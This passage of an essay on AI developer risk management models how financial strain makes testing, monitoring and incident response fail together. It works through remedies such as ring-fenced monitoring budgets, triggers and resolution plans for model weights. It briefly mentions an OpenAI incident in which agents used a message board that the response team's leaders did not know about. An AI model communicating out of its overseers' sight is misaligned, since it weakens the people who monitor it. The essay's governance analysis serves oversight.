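| Entry | Chance per year, normal / strained | Depends on | Feeds | Owner |
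|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial strain | One year in five | Sales, lenders, investors | Safety hiring budget, release dates | Finance chief |
| Testing misses a serious problem | 2% / 20% | Safety hiring budget, release date | Work for monitoring | Head of testing |
| Monitoring misses it | 2% / 20% | Safety hiring budget | Work for incident response | Head of monitoring |
| Incident response fails to contain it | 2% / 20% | Safety hiring budget | Harm to outsiders | Head of incident response |
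| The problem gets past all three | 0.0008% / 0.8% | All three safeguards | Lost customers, financial strain | Chief executive |

Sorting the "depends on" column shows the safety hiring budget three times. The last row also feeds into the first, so there is a loop. An ordinary risk register would show three separate failure rates of 5.6%, each with a competent owner.

The developer should also assign an owner to the dependency that the three safeguards share. The finance chief is responsible for financial strain, but could relieve it by cutting the safety hiring budget. Someone responsible for all three safeguards should therefore have to approve any cut to that budget.

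### Screening the pairs

A register with 20 risks contains 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. If five people discuss each pair for 15 minutes, discussing all the pairs would take about 240 hours of staff time, or six weeks' work for one person. Discussing the groups of three at the same rate would take another 36 weeks.

Most of the time spent checking every pair of risks would be wasted. *Reviewing and visualizing the interactions of natural hazards* identifies 90 interactions among 21 hazards, out of 441 possible if each hazard could trigger any hazard, including itself. Risks inside one company may be more closely connected than natural hazards, but many pairs will still have little to do with each other.

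One person who knows the register can screen all the pairs in about a day, at two minutes each. The screener first asks whether the two risks together would do much more harm than the sum of their separate harms. If not, the screener drops the pair, because correlation doesn't change the expected loss when harms add up. For each remaining pair, the screener checks whether the two risks share a dependency or one contributes to the other. Linked pairs go on to the next step. An unlinked pair does so only if multiplying the two probabilities already gives a worryingly high result, as it did for stolen weights and broken monitoring.

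Used alone, this screen would discard the most important combination at the fictional developer. Testing and monitoring can both fail without causing harm as long as incident response works, so the screener would drop that pair, and the other two pairs of safeguards for the same reason. Checking all 1,140 groups of three would find the problem, but sorting the "depends on" column would also find it and takes only a minute. Any dependency that appears under several safeguards should go straight to the next step.

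This work takes little time if the company keeps it short, which matters because some safety staff will object that it draws attention away from dangers they already understand. A full round of tests at the developer in the opening example takes 72 person-weeks, and two testers who spent two days on screening and mapping would use about 1% of that. The work will take longer if the company keeps adding chains to study, so it could limit itself to three or four and drop one whenever it adds another.

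### From a short list to the total risk

People from finance and each safety team then map the remaining chains together. If they have no data on failure rates, they can choose a range that spans a factor of ten, as Wisakanto and colleagues do. The person in charge of each safeguard should give one range for normal years and another for strained years. If nobody can defend even a rough range, a stress test is more useful than a guess.

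The board can then judge the total risk. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* compares a company's risk tolerance to a budget, which the company divides among the capabilities it wants to develop. A developer that mainly wants better coding, for instance, might allot more of the budget to cyber risk.

Adding up the risk estimates works well if the risks are separate, but financial strain can raise all of them together. Suppose a board accepts up to a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe, and the estimates for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks are 0.25% each in a normal year. The total is about 0.75%. If strain doubles all three, the total in a strained year is about 1.5%. If one year in five is strained, the average is about 0.9%, which is within the limit, but the company exceeds the limit in every strained year. The board has to decide whether its limit applies to the average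 or to each year, and it can't do that if it sees only one figure.

### Choosing a remedy

The register often points to several possible remedies, and the most obvious one may achieve almost nothing. The fictional developer's three safeguards all fail together with probability 0.00161. Suppose the head of monitoring asks for better software that would halve the team's failure rate in normal years, from 0.02 to 0.01. The probability of a triple failure becomes

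0.8 × 0.02 × 0.01 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.20³ = 0.001603

which is only 0.2% lower, because nearly all triple failures happen in strained years. If the company instead ring-fences monitoring, so that its failure rate stays at 0.02 even under strain, the probability is

0.8 × 0.02³ + 0.2 × 0.20 × 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.000166

This is almost ten times lower than before, and well within the board's limit of 1 in 1,000.

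| Change | Probability that all three fail | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001606 | – |
| Halve monitoring's failure rate in normal years | 0.001603 | 0.2% |
| Halve the chance of financial strain | 0.000807 | 50% |
| Ring-fence monitoring | 0.000166 | 90% |
| Ring-fence monitoring and testing | 0.000022 | 99% |

Ring-fencing testing or incident response instead of monitoring would give the same result, so the company could start with whichever is cheapest to protect.

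These results depend on the ring-fence holding in every strained year and on the cuts not moving to the other two safeguards. If managers break the ring-fence in half of the strained years, the probability is 0.00089, a little over half the original figure. If protecting monitoring raised the other two safeguards' failure rates under strain from 20% to 30%, the probability would be 0.00037, still less than a quarter of the figure without the ring-fence. The benefit would disappear only if both rates reached about 63%.

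A protected budget can keep a monitoring team fully staffed, but the team may still dismiss an alert because the company is desperate to release a product.

The comparison also slightly understates the benefit of the new software, because it assumes that the software helps only in normal years. If the software also halved the failure rate during a hiring freeze, it would halve the chance of a triple failure.

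The tenfold rise in failure rates under strain affects this comparison most. Ring-fencing monitoring is better than halving its normal failure rate only if strain raises all three failure rates by more than about 70%. Some of Rose's estimates for small airlines are above that threshold and others are below it, while the effects in the injury studies are far below it. A developer that expects only mild strain should therefore buy the software instead of ring-fencing monitoring.

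Some remedies don't need yearly funding. Ziosi and colleagues describe an order of preference from product safety, in which designers first try to make the product itself safe, then add guards, and rely on warnings last, because guards can fail and people ignore warnings. For an AI model, the closest equivalent of safe design is filtering dangerous material out of the training data. Some early evidence suggests that filtering can leave a model without knowledge of complex scientific subjects, though it works less well for simpler tendencies such as abusive language. If filtering works for pathogens, a later budget cut won't reverse its effect on the model.

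### Making a protected budget hold

Outsiders could neither check nor enforce OpenAI's promise of computing power for its Superalignment team. Other industries have learned to distinguish a promise to pay from money already set aside.

Wyoming let the coal company Alpha Natural Resources guarantee $411 million of mine clean-up with little more than its own promise to pay. After Alpha filed for bankruptcy in 2015, the state initially settled for a priority claim on $61 million. American nuclear plant owners usually have to pay into a trust they don't control, which is set aside for dismantling the plant. When the Californian utility PG&E went bankrupt in 2019, the money for dismantling its Diablo Canyon plant was already in such a trust. A trust can still be too small if the owner underestimated the cost, but creditors can't easily take the money for something else.

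An AI developer could pay for a year of monitoring in advance through a similar trust. This would give a company short of cash less flexibility, but the loss would be fairly small. Suppose the company has $90 million and spends $10 million more each month than it earns, so its cash will last nine months. If it puts $20 million in trust for a year of monitoring, it has $70 million left, but its monthly shortfall drops to about $8.3 million because it has already paid for monitoring. The remaining cash will then last 8.4 months.

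Money in a trust wouldn't guarantee computing power, which may be scarcer than money. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to records of how a company allocates its computing power, so auditors could check whether monitoring received its share.

### Triggers and who acts on them

A trigger is a decision that a company makes in advance about what it will do when an indicator reaches a certain level. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* gives a fictional example in which a model that scores 60% on a public hacking test may be developed only under a specified level of security. Companies don't always make such links clear. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores one company's framework 25% on this point because it doesn't map capability levels to required levels of containment.

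A developer could use the same form of rule for its own condition. The levels below are only examples.

| Indicator | Level | What follows | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months of cash at the current rate of spending | Below 12 | Nobody cuts a safety team before checking the register for shared dependencies | Finance chief and risk officer |
| Months of cash at the current rate of spending | Below 6 | The board must approve each release | Board risk committee |
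| Testers available for the next release | Below 10 of the 12 required | The release date moves | Risk officer |
| Testing days completed | Below the planned 30 | The model doesn't go on sale | Risk officer |

Airlines follow a staffing rule of this kind. An American airliner must carry roughly one flight attendant for every 50 seats, and if one falls ill, the airline has to find a replacement before the plane can leave. The rule causes delays, but nobody has to argue before departure about whether the flight would be safe with fewer attendants.

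Financial triggers have a weaker record. U.S. law requires supervisors to act when a bank's capital falls below set levels, but this did not prevent heavy losses to the deposit insurance fund after 2008. The U.S. Government Accountability Office concluded in 2011 that the triggers often came too late, because a bank's capital tends to fall only after the bank is in trouble. An AI developer should therefore act while it still has several months' cash. But start-ups often have less than a year's cash between funding rounds, so the 12-month trigger should prompt a check of the register rather than a halt.

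The cash triggers may never matter for a rich developer, and Anthropic had ample reserves in late 2026. Danger can also grow when there is more money to be made, as it did in the American mines when metal prices rose. Testing days and staff numbers would show the effects of a rush to sell as well as a shortage of money.

Managers can manipulate all these indicators. Lehman Brothers moved about $50 billion off its balance sheet at the end of a quarter in 2008 to make its debts look smaller. A developer could likewise delay paying suppliers until after the day it counts its cash, call ordinary engineers "testers", or fill 30 days with easy tests. Using monthly averages would help with the cash figure. To check the testing, an independent team could plant known flaws and count how many the testers miss. Out of 50 planted flaws, a team with a 2% miss rate would miss about one, compared with about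 ten at a 20% miss rate. The count would also give the company some evidence of how much strain weakens its safeguards, though planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones.

Whoever acts on a trigger should not benefit from ignoring it. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* recommends a senior risk officer who advises and challenges managers but makes no risk decisions. To fit this recommendation, my table's release rules would need a small change so that the risk officer reports that the team is too small, and the release date then moves automatically under the rule.

 

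These rules also require managers to report their own company's weaknesses. A finance chief may fear that a warning about cash will leak and frighten lenders or staff. The warning could go to only a few people and give a range, such as "six to twelve months". The board also needs a source of information that doesn't depend on the chief executive. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) argues that developers don't follow best practice in governing risk. Internal auditors work for the company but report to a committee of the board, so they could check the cash figure and the staff count without a manager's permission.

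Research on banks gives some support for independent reporting lines. Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid found in 2012 that banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had better returns during the financial crisis than those whose officer reported to the chief executive. Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli found in 2013 that American banks with stronger and more independent risk management before the crisis had fewer bad loans during it. But careful banks may have chosen both safer loans and stronger risk officers, and neither study measured harm to the public. A reporting line is also useless while the chief risk officer's job is vacant, as it was at Silicon Valley Bank for about eight months of 2022, the year before the bank collapsed.

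### Recovery and resolution plans

Large banks write two kinds of plan for financial trouble. A recovery plan explains how the bank would save itself, for instance by selling one of its businesses. A resolution plan, or "living will", explains how the authorities could close the bank or break it up without stopping services that other people need.

Regulators have used these plans to force useful preparation. In April 2016 American regulators rejected the living wills of five of the eight largest banks as not credible. Four of the five had fixed the problems by December, and the regulators restricted the growth of the fifth, Wells Fargo, until it did so in 2017. The plans have a weaker record in a crisis. Swiss authorities had a plan for resolving Credit Suisse, but in March 2023 they arranged for UBS to buy it instead, partly because they feared that using the plan would spread the panic.

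An AI developer's recovery plan could list what it would cut first, with the safety teams near the end. Its resolution plan should answer a few practical questions:

- Where is every copy of the model weights, and who can delete it?
- Who can switch the service off if monitoring stops?
- Which security staff must stay, and what would the company pay them to do so?
- What would a buyer have to promise before receiving the weights?

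The plan should also set aside money to guard the weights until a sale. 23andMe took nearly four months to complete a sale after filing for bankruptcy, so enough money for six months would be a reasonable minimum. A plan can't bind a bankruptcy court, but it would mean the people in charge didn't have to search for copies of the weights while staff were leaving.

### Reviews after incidents

An incident is the best opportunity to find dependencies that nobody put in the register. Staff can compare what failed with what they had predicted in the register, and add whatever was missing. Before the Hugging Face break-in, a "depends on" column might have shown that two of OpenAI's barriers relied on the same software service, but only if somebody had thought to record it.

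The company should complete the review before it restarts whatever it stopped. OpenAI resumed its tests in July before the leaders of its response team knew about the agents' message board. They could have learned about it earlier if every team listed under a failed safeguard had been required to report what it had seen. Reviewers should also check whether the response has weakened anything else, for example by taking testers away from the next release.

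Companies could also learn from near misses, including one another's, but public arrangements for sharing them are still weak. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### When a simple map is enough

A small developer should usually stop at a simple map if its model couldn't help cause a catastrophe even with every safeguard switched off. Joint failures of those safeguards could still hurt customers, but the developer can probably find the important ones in half a day with a whiteboard.

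The full procedure might take 30 working days in its first year. At a company with one safety engineer, that is about a seventh of the engineer's time, which would probably be better spent testing the model. The map is also likely to list the same engineer for testing, monitoring and incident response. Even without estimating a probability, the company can see that one resignation would disrupt all three jobs. It needs to train a second person or pay an outside firm to take over one of them.

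Koessler and Schuett advise companies to weigh the cost of a technique against the value of the information it would provide. A small developer should do more than draw the map when its case for releasing a model depends on several safeguards working at once, or when a numerical estimate would change what it does next. If the managers would protect the monitoring budget whether strain made failures three times or ten times as likely, they can do so without the estimate.
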